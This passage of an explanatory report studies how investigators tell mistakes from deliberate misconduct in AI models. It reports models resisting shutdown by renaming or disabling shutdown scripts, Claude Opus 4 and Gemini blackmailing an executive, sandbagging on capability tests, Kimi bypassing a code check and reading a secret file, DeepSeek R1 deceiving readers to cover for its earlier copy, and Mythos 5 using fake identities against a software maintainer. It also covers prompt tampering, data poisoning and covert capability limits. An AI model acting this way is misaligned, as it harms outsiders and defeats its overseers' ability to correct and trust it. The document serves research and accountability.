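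One of the authors replied that they had designed both changes for R1 and then applied them to o3 once, without searching for a change that worked on o3. The author also saw a flaw in the earlier evidence. If the prompt says the evaluators want to know whether the model can be deployed, only a threat about deployment conflicts with the prompt, so only that threat would cause confusion.

The critic then produced results from prompts without that sentence. With a minimal prompt, the threat of losing deployment and knowledge still lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6 points, and the harmless consequences still had no significant effect. The author accepted that this answered the objection, regretted the strong wording about o3, and agreed that the post could have misled readers. They remained confident about R1, whose full reasoning they could read, but thought it was worth varying the consequences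 for R1 too.

The critic's argument about o3 is more convincing, but it supports only the modest claim that o3 scored low at least partly because it wanted to avoid the consequences. It doesn't establish that o3 valued its own survival, since o3 may have thought its user wanted it deployed. The two studies also used different documentation, so confusion could still explain o3's low scores in Kroiz and Singh's version.

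Even R1's low scores may not be due entirely to confusion. When Kroiz and Singh added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, R1 still scored low in 34.9% of runs. In some of those runs, it acknowledged the sentence and then reasoned that it had to avoid doing too well in order to be deployed.

A model's written reasoning does not always show whether a low score was deliberate. Højmark, a researcher at Apollo, reports that a related model often tried to work out how the evaluators would grade it and wrongly concluded that it was supposed to perform poorly. OpenAI found reasoning of this kind in an experimental model that was so elaborate that its staff struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

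### Separating the explanations for version 2

The developer can start by searching version 2's 118 failed transcripts for refusals, which are usually easy to see. It can then train a copy of version 2 on one solved hacking task and rerun the other 199. A large rise in the score would be evidence against a lack of ability. It would not show whether the cause was sandbagging or poor elicitation, but the developer may not need to know that to make the release decision. If the trained copy solves 100 tasks, the developer should add the safeguards whatever the reason for the original score.

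To find out why a score is low, the developer needs a comparison in which only the stakes change. *Propensities Please* gives a model the same harmless tasks with and without a note describing them as tests of a dangerous ability. A missing skill or a clumsy prompt should lower both scores about equally. If the score is lower with the note, the model is reacting to the note. It may be refusing the tasks or taking the note as a request to fail.

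The developer can check for misreading by stating clearly that it wants the model's best performance and varying the consequences of a high score. If version 2 does badly only when a high score threatens its deployment or its abilities, misreading becomes much less likely. A written plan to fail would rule out inability for that task, but the model might still believe it was doing what the user wanted.

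Honest models in the auditing game made strange mistakes, scored close to round numbers and improved after a new prompt, so these signs are poor evidence of sandbagging.

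## Odd behaviour in deployed systems: fault or interference by a person

Once a model is on sale, its developer learns of many surprises from users' complaints. Users see only the answers, and when these get worse or turn strange, some conclude that the company or one of its employees did it on purpose. They are sometimes right, but the company they suspect usually holds the records that could settle the question.

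### Claude's decline in the summer of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported worse and less consistent answers. Some got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text. Some also accused Anthropic of deliberately weakening the model to cope with demand.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs. From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how traffic was distributed made this worse on August 29, and by August 31 the error affected 16% of those requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get repeated bad responses while another noticed nothing. A second bug occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should have been very unlikely, which explains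 the Thai characters. The third sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

Anthropic matched the bugs to dated changes in its systems, then fixed or reversed those changes. The symptoms also fit a fault better than a deliberate attempt to save computing power. A company might shorten the model's reasoning for that purpose, but it would gain nothing by putting Thai characters in an English sentence.

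Outsiders still have only Anthropic's word that these bugs caused all the complaints and that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. The company's own evidence was incomplete because its usual tests had missed the decline and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which it occurred. Staff reversed one change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the bug there. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident notice, had denied any intentional degradation on September 9, when it named only two of the bugs and the investigation was still running.

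### Deliberate changes to Claude in 2026

Complaints returned in spring 2026, this time about the coding tool Claude Code. According to TechDefused, the testing platform BridgeBench reported that Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The researcher Paul Calcraft then pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that performance on comparable tasks had changed only modestly.

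Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that staff made. On March 4, they lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. On March 26, they tried to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. On April 16, they added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) that limited how much Claude wrote between actions. A broader test later showed that this line lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

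Whether the decline was deliberate depends on the change. Staff chose the lower reasoning setting knowing that it made the model slightly less capable in their own tests, and they told users about it in the program. They also added the length limit on purpose, but their tests had given them no reason to expect worse code. Nobody meant to erase the model's reasoning on every turn. Anthropic wrote in the same post, "We never intentionally degrade our models", which is defensible only if "models" excludes the settings Anthropic chooses for them.

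Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the company disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. The limits would "not be visible to the user". They could work by rewriting the prompt or altering the model's internal activity, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

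Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics called this "secret sabotage". Within a day of the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. According to a company statement in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it had chosen invisible limits because users can probe visible safeguards, so those take longer to make robust. Anthropic would now send flagged requests to an older model and notify the user. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement, but the revised introduction describes only the new safeguards, so copies like Willison's are useful evidence of what the company first planned.

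The critics had learned of the restriction by reading about it, but in November 2026 users claimed to see sabotage in Claude's work. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. The developer also had Gemini audit other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down the developer's tools. This is weak evidence because two training runs can differ in many ways and the auditor was a rival product.

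Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage anything. He suspected that Claude kept following rules it had set itself during long tasks. However, Anthropic had announced that it trained the new Fable 5.2 to be no better than the older Opus 5.5 at certain work that speeds up AI development. Cornelißen found no independent investigation of the sabotage claims and noted that the training limit might also affect work that users consider ordinary. The June episode makes the suspicion of sabotage more reasonable than it would have been in 2025, because Anthropic is now known to have tried a hidden limit.

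### Grok's changed instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one of these questions was about a baseball player's statistics. Grok told another user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reports. Musk had publicly made similar claims about South Africa, so outsiders had reason to suspect that somebody at xAI had made Grok raise the topic.

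Nobody could rule out a fault from Grok's answers alone, because a bug might have fed the same political post into every conversation. The next day, xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 on the morning of the incident. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed code review, according to the company's statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

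If that account is accurate, somebody interfered deliberately, since nobody types such an instruction by accident. But the description "unauthorised" comes from xAI. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what happened to the personnel involved. Outsiders don't know who made the change, so they cannot tell whether an employee acted alone or a manager asked for it.

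xAI then posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to The Decoder (2025). This lets outsiders look for a suspicious instruction, provided that the published prompt is the one Grok actually receives. In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the prompt, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. Whoever wrote that directive did so deliberately but need not have wanted or foreseen the result.

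Grok's remark about its creators fitted xAI's later account, but not everything a model says about itself can be checked. In the November 2026 dispute, some users treated Claude's admissions as proof. Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, objected that asking a model proves nothing, because models almost always apologise, even for correct choices, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026). If a model repeats an instruction from its prompt, an investigator can check the prompt, whereas an apology for a slow program refers to nothing that anyone can look up.

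### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged ByteDance's training runs and caused millions of dollars in damage. Outsiders had these rumours but no oddly behaving product to examine. According to it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars*, a recording about "malicious code" circulated, and somebody published a page the same day calling it a fake.

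Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that ByteDance then confirmed it had dismissed the intern in August for interference, but called the reports of damage exaggerated. Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* adds that the company had also informed the intern's university and industry associations. So ByteDance had known for about two months and spoke publicly only after the rumours spread.

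ByteDance's confirmation showed that the company believed somebody had interfered, but not how it knew. Its later lawsuit against the intern is better evidence than the press statement, because the defendant can contest the claims and a court can examine the code. The size of the damage is harder to judge. A company has reason to play down its losses in public but claim them in full from a defendant, yet ByteDance sued for only $1.1 million, about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million.

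### Records that separate a fault from interference

The most useful record is usually the change history, which lists each alteration to the code, prompts and settings, with its author, time and reviewer. But an innocent change can look like sabotage. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped words. They removed it in a rewrite on August 26, 2025, because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper fault behind some of that summer's bad answers. Someone looking for a saboteur would have found that an employee deleted a protection just before quality fell. The stated reason for the change and its review make the innocent explanation credible, if somebody wrote them down at the time.

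Access logs show who could have interfered, including people who left no visible change. They are often most useful for ruling people out. In March 2026, the US government argued that Anthropic might sabotage military systems that used Claude. Anthropic told the court it had no access that would let it disable or alter the model during operations, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. If the military's logs confirm this, they rule out interference by Anthropic after delivery, but not something built into the model beforehand.

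A signed prompt lets investigators check that the system is running what the company approved. When reviewers approve a prompt, software takes a fingerprint of it, as with sealed transcripts, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Any later edit makes the signature invalid. If xAI's servers had accepted only signed prompts, the 3:15 a.m. edit would have failed unless somebody with a key had signed it. A valid signature would have pointed to an approved change or a stolen key, and either would have been easier to investigate than a change described only as "unauthorised".

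Timing helps to narrow the search. Complaints about Claude jumped on August 29, 2025, the day of the traffic change, but staff did not see the connection at first. It is just as easy to blame the wrong change, because a company that makes ten changes a day will find one shortly before any jump in complaints. Reversing the suspected changes one at a time is a better way to identify the cause. The history of the change responsible can then help to show whether anyone intended the effect. As with transcripts, the company has to keep these records where no suspect can edit them.

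Outcome statistics seldom work as well. If Claude normally succeeded on half of all requests, and the hidden limits of June 2026 made it fail every request they affected, its success rate across all users would fall from 50% to 49.985%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, a reviewer would need about 170 million requests from before the change and as many from after it, even with no noise from servers or scaffolds.

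Whether an investigator can detect the limits depends heavily on whose requests they count. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly 30% of their requests and lower their success rate to 35%, a drop that about 170 requests before and after would reveal. A drop confined to one subject also fits a filter better than a faulty server, which should affect recipes as well as chip designs. But the model may just be weak at that subject. Cornelißen cites commenters who found Claude and OpenAI's Codex equally clumsy at tasks outside well-documented areas.

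### Poisoned and accidentally bad training data

Training data raises the same problem at an earlier stage, because it may contain accidental mistakes or someone may have poisoned it by planting examples to make the model misbehave. Accidental errors tend to reflect the process that produced them. If 480 of 500 wrong answers come from one supplier's delivery, a broken conversion script is the first thing to check. Planted examples tend to share content that serves someone's purpose. If the 500 wrong answers come from 40 unrelated sources but all contain the same rare phrase and recommend the same insecure command, somebody probably selected them.

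The pattern of wrong answers can't settle whether someone tampered with the data, because a careful attacker can imitate ordinary errors and a script that mishandles a particular phrase can create a regularity that looks planned. Investigators therefore need to know where each record came from, who added it and whether it still matches the original. An edit to a public web page shortly before a known data collection, reversed soon afterwards, would be more suspicious than even a large number of wrong answers. Investigators can test whether the suspect records caused the behaviour by retraining a small model without them, but they need other evidence to identify who added the records.

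### What a company gains from its explanation

A company that investigates itself also chooses the words for what it found. By calling the cause an "unauthorised modification", it blames one person and suggests that its policy was sound. If it calls the cause a "bug", it admits incompetence but denies that the behaviour was deliberate, which it may prefer when users suspect it of cheating them. Critics similarly object that the phrase "rogue agents" shifts the blame to a model.

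How much such a statement proves depends on how likely the company would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a company would blame a lone employee 90% of the time when the employee had acted alone, and 45% of the time when managers had approved the change. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the statement only doubles the odds that the employee acted alone. The Decoder notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February 2025. Either the company had failed to secure the prompt after the first incident, or it was reusing a convenient explanation, and the public statements don't show which.

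Blaming an individual also reflects badly on the company, because it reveals that one person could do the damage. ByteDance seems to have recognised this. Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* reports that the company's statement stressed that the intern worked in the commercial technology team and had no experience in its AI Lab. That made the incident sound peripheral, but it also meant that an intern had been able to disrupt a training project.

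Admissions that embarrass a company deserve more weight than ones that excuse it, so Anthropic's acknowledgement that it chose the lower reasoning setting is more credible than its general denial of intentional degradation. Details also make an account more credible if outsiders can check them. Users could compare the dates in the 2025 postmortem with their own saved conversations, and those who had seen Thai characters knew that part was true. Nobody outside xAI could check the claim that the change had bypassed review, although an independent auditor with access to the change history probably could have done so in an afternoon.

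## Mistake or intent: testing why a model acted

The fifth premise of the argument for tampering, that the interference was deliberate, is easier to test for a model than for a person. Investigators who suspect an employee can look for messages, access logs and a motive, but they can't recreate the situation and change one detail, as they often can with a model. If they have kept the model's files and instructions, they can alter one sentence, run the model several hundred times and count how often it does the same thing, though the results can be hard to interpret.

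### Working definitions of intent and mistake

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. It distinguishes misalignment, in which the model knowingly goes against the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it does so unknowingly.

Under these definitions, a model can interfere on purpose and still be mistaken about what the user wants. Suppose a model renames the script that is about to shut it down, because it believes the user wants it to finish its task first. It meant to disable the script, so this is tampering, but it did not knowingly defy the user. An investigator has to find out whether the model meant to interfere and whether it knew the user would object.

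Behaviour alone rarely settles either point. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many claims about human-like misconduct in models need stronger evidence. They list four things that can produce the same behaviour: an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a habit from training such as "finish the task", and a genuine goal. Any of the four could lead a model to rename the shutdown script. They add that intention has no agreed formal definition, so researchers measure substitutes such as the model's statements or internal activity, and these often reflect cues in the prompt.

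The real explanation may also be one that nobody had listed. When testers put fake defamatory material about Anthropic into Claude Opus 4.5's search results, the model made up different results, which looked like an attempt to protect its maker. A closer look suggested that it had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that uses planted text to take control of a model. It had been trained to ignore such text.

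### Changing one thing and running the model again

*Model Incrimination* studies six situations where models behave badly. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about its motive. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts, change the situation accordingly, run the model again and compare how often the behaviour occurs. If a model cheats because a task is long, shortening the task should reduce the cheating, while clarifying the rule should make little difference. If it misread the rule, the reverse should hold. An experiment can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same result, however large the effect.

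This approach predates today's chatbots. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) explained the behaviour of simple agents in grid worlds by manipulating their surroundings. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated the approach. One AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's answers and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and usually collecting 30 new answers each time. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured changes but not the written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong.

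Thirty answers are enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. If a model misbehaves in 13% of runs and an edit halves that rate, investigators need about 320 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They also have to count misbehaviour the same way throughout. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored one set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

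AI readers may also be slow to suggest bad motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a model explained the conduct of an employee who had discovered wrongdoing by colleagues. It named a competitive motive in at most 1% of its answers, and in 55% to 93% when the story mentioned a grudge against those colleagues. The employee was human, so the result may not carry over to transcripts of AI agents. Still, a reviewer who relies on an AI reader should ask it explicitly to consider sabotage.

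Changing one feature at a time can miss a cause, because if either of two reasons is enough to make a model act, removing only one changes nothing. In one experiment, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and found a legal document showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model raised the problem in the email in 65% of runs. This fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, and to about 3% only when they removed several other reasons as well. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once several other reasons were gone.

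The same experiment showed why the model's stated reasons need checking. Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives, and the motive with the largest measured effect was not the one it cited most often. When only the recipient changed, it disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a regulator in 23% and to a landlord in 11%. A model that mainly wanted to stop human rights abuses should have told the regulator more often.

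### Kimi K2 Thinking and the tedious fixes

In one of the six situations in *Model Incrimination*, researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking a routine coding job: add an automatic check to a software library, then save a small file to the project. The check looked for code that handles the wrong kind of data, and it blocked the save until every such error was gone. The library already contained many of these errors. Kimi could fix them all or bypass the check, which its instructions did not allow. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

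The model's reasoning contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". If it was avoiding effort, it should have taken the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, but that decline alone would also fit a model that wanted to fix the errors and struggled when there were many.

Another possibility was that Kimi thought it wasn't supposed to touch the old errors. In that case, it should sometimes have said so when the researchers described the situation and asked what ought to happen, but it never did. They concluded that Kimi was avoiding the work on purpose.

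They then tried to find out whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove of the workaround. If it did, it might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. Only a broad review would expose the workaround. Kimi never showed the expected preference for a narrow review after taking a workaround.

The researchers concluded that Kimi's laziness was real, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They say the conclusion about misalignment rests on an absence of evidence, and that confounds limit their confidence in it. Kimi might have suspected a test, or failed to see what a narrow review would miss.

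The argument has another gap. Under the definitions, misalignment requires only that the model knew and went ahead, and people who cut corners at work don't always cover it up. Suppose half of all models that knowingly broke such a rule would choose the narrow review. Kimi didn't choose it, which would then halve the odds that it knew. Thousands more runs of the same test would hardly lower those odds further, because they would only confirm that Kimi doesn't hide its work in this way.

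Kimi's sensible advice about the errors doesn't settle what it knew either. In another test, it sometimes cheated by reading a file that contained a secret number. When researchers asked in the same conversation whether this had been legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time, but it never said so when they presented the same transcript as somebody else's work. A model can evidently judge the same act differently as the actor and as an outsider, so its answer in one role is a poor guide to what it "knew" in the other.

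### Models that resisted being shut down

Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine it was running on. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it. Many readers took this as a sign that models want to survive.

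Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model complied at once.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
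| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

Not all of the 16% of runs that failed in the second version were sabotage. In some, Gemini merely listed the files in a folder, while in others it tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it. In every failed run, its reasoning mentioned finishing its task or saving its progress, and in 89% of them it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

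o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs with the clarified instructions either. Zero failures in 1,000 runs still leave room for a true rate of up to 0.3%, and zero in 500 for up to 0.6%. Google DeepMind's team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, without ruling out a mild preference for survival. Palisade had also tried clearer wording, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and Google DeepMind's team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own.

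The threat to wipe the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added it only to the version with clarified instructions, where compliance was already 100%. The result shows that any wish to survive was too weak to override an explicit order. Adding the threat to the ambiguous version could have shown whether it increased resistance.

Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that the model may well have reasoned that a shutdown would obstruct its goal, but given more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that would help a model reach its goal. Neel Nanda, one of the investigators, replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task differs from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and is enough to explain the results. Habryka considered avoiding shutdown to finish a task to be the problem already, because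 being shut down obstructs almost any task.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. A Palisade researcher also accepted that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and said Palisade had never claimed otherwise. It remains uncertain whether the models knew they were disobeying. It may be too generous to call the instructions in the second version ambiguous, since they told the models fairly plainly to comply. One commenter compared it to a maths quiz in which the pupil has to hand over the pen if somebody comes to take it. A pupil who hid the pen could hardly claim that the instructions were unclear.

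### What a fall in the rate shows

Anthropic tested models in simulations that presented a choice between failure and serious misconduct. In the best-known test, the simulation gave a model information that an executive planned to shut it down and was hiding an indiscretion. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the indiscretion in 96% of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 95%. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misconduct in these tests.

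The prompt in a blackmail test told models to consider what their situation meant for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. When Hopman and colleagues deleted this instruction, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on its blackmail rate.

The fall in blackmail without the instruction shows that the instruction contributed to it, but not that the model acted innocently when it received the instruction. The model may have taken the instruction as a cue that the story called for drastic action. Or the instruction may have drawn its attention to a threat, which it then knowingly removed by coercion. Blackmail would fall without the instruction under either explanation. Even without it, Opus 4.1 still chose blackmail in almost one run in five.

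The edit in the shutdown experiment is more informative because it clarified what the user wanted. If bad behaviour stops after such a clarification, a misunderstanding becomes a more plausible explanation. Deleting a nudge from the blackmail prompt gave Opus 4.1 no new information about whether anyone would approve of blackmail.

Even when clarifying an instruction stops the behaviour, that is only modest evidence that the model had misunderstood. Suppose clarification would stop the behaviour in 95% of cases where the model had misunderstood, and in 60% of cases where it had knowingly disobeyed but cared only mildly about getting its way. If the behaviour stops, the odds of misunderstanding rise by a factor of only about 1.6, whereas if it continues, the odds of knowing disobedience rise by a factor of 8. These percentages are invented, but the imbalance is likely to be real for any model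 that usually follows explicit orders. The same weakness was central to the dispute over why o3 did badly on arithmetic tests.

A reminder can have this effect too. Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to write a prompt that improved another model's mathematics, but it often copied answers from the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when it had to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers took this as a sign that the copying came from poor judgement rather than cheating. But a deliberate cheat might also stop, because being asked suggests that somebody is checking.

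It is still useful to know whether a behaviour depends on circumstances, because this shows how far it is likely to spread. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and instructions did little to prevent it, but most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. It would have been more worrying if the cheating had continued. A developer that knows what triggers a behaviour may be able to remove the trigger without determining what the model intended, although this would not help if the model looked for other opportunities.

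### Whether written reasoning shows the cause

The method starts from the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the model. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge who was in the wrong in personal stories, and added a suggestion that the story's author was. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. The researchers searched 500 responses from each model and found that Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in only 4 and DeepSeek in 113, though the search could have missed some.

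They traced much of the influence to the models' internal activity at the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks. Someone who read only the reasoning would seldom have suspected the suggestion's influence. Deleting the suggestion and rerunning the model would reveal its effect, but an investigator would first have to think of doing this.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), found that observers consistently predicted a model's behaviour on related questions better when they could read its explanations. This supports using a model's reasoning as a source of hypotheses, which is all the two-step method requires. A written plan to deceive the user is stronger evidence of intent than the lack of one is of innocence, because a model can easily omit a motive but has less reason to invent an incriminating one, unless it is role-playing.

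Tools that read a model's internal activity do not yet reliably show why it acted. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Access to any of three such tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the behaviour and the relevant feature of the prompt, but almost never the causal link between them. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might do better on elaborate deception.

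The finding matters when someone claims that a model "viewed" a forbidden act as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it seen the act as forbidden, and Karvonen and colleagues argue that investigators should test this by experiment where they can. On the related question of persuasion, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts, in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, that evidence from a model's internals alone would convince many people that the model was dangerous.

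Asking the model why it acted has no clear advantage either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model's predictions about itself were no better than the other model's predictions about it, so they found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. They cite earlier studies that disagree about this.

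### Whether models have motives

The definitions assume that a model either knew or did not know what the user wanted, which may not always be a sensible description. One part of a model's computation could represent an act as wrong while another part produces the act, and the model may never combine the two in anything like a decision. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that much current misbehaviour comes from "subconscious" drives, motivated reasoning and confabulation rather than from a plan, but still treats it as a serious problem.

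DeepSeek R1's conduct in a test about tampering is hard to classify as either a mistake or intentional. R1 had to report on an evaluation that somebody had sabotaged. It deceived its readers about this in 46.9% of runs when the saboteur was an earlier copy of R1, but in only 7.4% when the saboteur was a developer. This looked like loyalty, and R1's reasoning referred to the need to be consistent with what "it" had done before. But the effect was much weaker when the researchers removed a line in which the earlier copy hoped R1 would understand.

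Models also don't seem to weigh consequences as a human conspirator would. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied whether a forbidden action would work and found little effect on how often models took it. The paper treats this as some evidence against strongly goal-driven misconduct, but warns that the models may not have noticed the difference, which was often subtler than the experiment's other changes.

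Model forensics researchers use "motive" to mean any simple factor that helps predict a model's behaviour across many situations. Laziness qualifies if Kimi also avoids tedious work in other tasks. Investigators can test this claim without answering questions about the model's inner life. But this definition also makes it harder to infer blame from a motive, because a model can have a tendency to do something without knowing that it is wrong. Investigators can avoid this problem by reporting which changes raised or lowered the rate of the behaviour, and keeping any conclusion about the model's knowledge separate.

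### Tests, deniable actions and the missing guilty cases

A model that recognises an experiment may behave differently in it. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, but it disclosed the problem about as often in those runs as in the others. This comparison could detect only suspicions that the model wrote down. The researchers also distinguish a model that finds its surroundings artificial from one that knows what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour to it. Awareness can also make a model look worse, as when some Gemini models recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and then took that action on purpose, apparently to play along.

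A capable saboteur would also prefer actions that look like mistakes. To weaken a monitoring system, it could introduce an ordinary-looking bug, and investigators might never be able to tell from a single transcript whether the bug was deliberate. They would have to look for a pattern over many tasks, such as bugs appearing more often in monitoring code than in other code of similar difficulty, or more often when nobody reviews the work. A researcher who studied o3's low scores complains that "the model is confused" has become an extremely common objection, and suspects that it often keeps written reasoning from being convincing evidence of misalignment.

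Published investigations mostly end in benign explanations. Advocates of model forensics have compiled ten such investigations, including the shutdown and blackmail cases. But they chose them to show that alarming behaviour often has an innocent cause, so we can't use the list to estimate how often it does. Even if the ten were a random sample and every verdict were correct, up to about 26% of such incidents could still be intentional (the 95% upper confidence limit when none of ten cases is intentional). Future models may also differ from those in the sample.

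The collection is also weak because it contains hardly any cases of deliberate tampering. A method that found an innocent explanation for every incident would have produced the same ten verdicts. To test whether investigators can recognise intent, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model acted deliberately.

Researchers have tried a crude version of this test with a model that has to pay back a friend. In one case, a hidden instruction also tells the model to send money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the model does the ordinary task, and the researchers then change that letter throughout the transcript. Both transcripts show a payment to the misspelt address, but a sound investigation should find that only the first model was pursuing a secret aim.

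### What to store so that an incident can be re-run

All of these experiments require investigators to recreate the situation. At a minimum, the developer has to store the full message history, a snapshot of the files the model was working on, and the same record of the exact set-up that a benchmark requires. If the system saves the files after every step, investigators can restart a long run from different points and find where the bad outcome became likely.

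Outside services are harder to preserve. A website may have changed since the incident, and sending a customer a second email would do real damage. Investigators can have another language model imitate the service's replies, but a poor imitation may alert the suspect model that it is being tested.

Before changing anything, investigators should check that the behaviour recurs in the recreated situation. If the model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs on average, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and far more to measure whether an edit makes it rarer. Investigations also take a lot of work, so a monitoring system that flags too many harmless transcripts will leave too little time to examine the suspicious ones.

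## How the incident reviews of 2026 judged intent

In July 2026, UK AISI and OpenAI each discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked outsiders, and Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. The agents had left fake accounts and malicious files behind, so it was clear that something improper had happened, whereas with version 2's score that had to be calculated. The investigators still had to work out what the agents had understood and wanted.

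### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

On July 28, security staff at UK AISI noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had run hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

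In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

Nine of 43 runs is 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. But one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so some of the nine cases may have happened only because of an earlier one.

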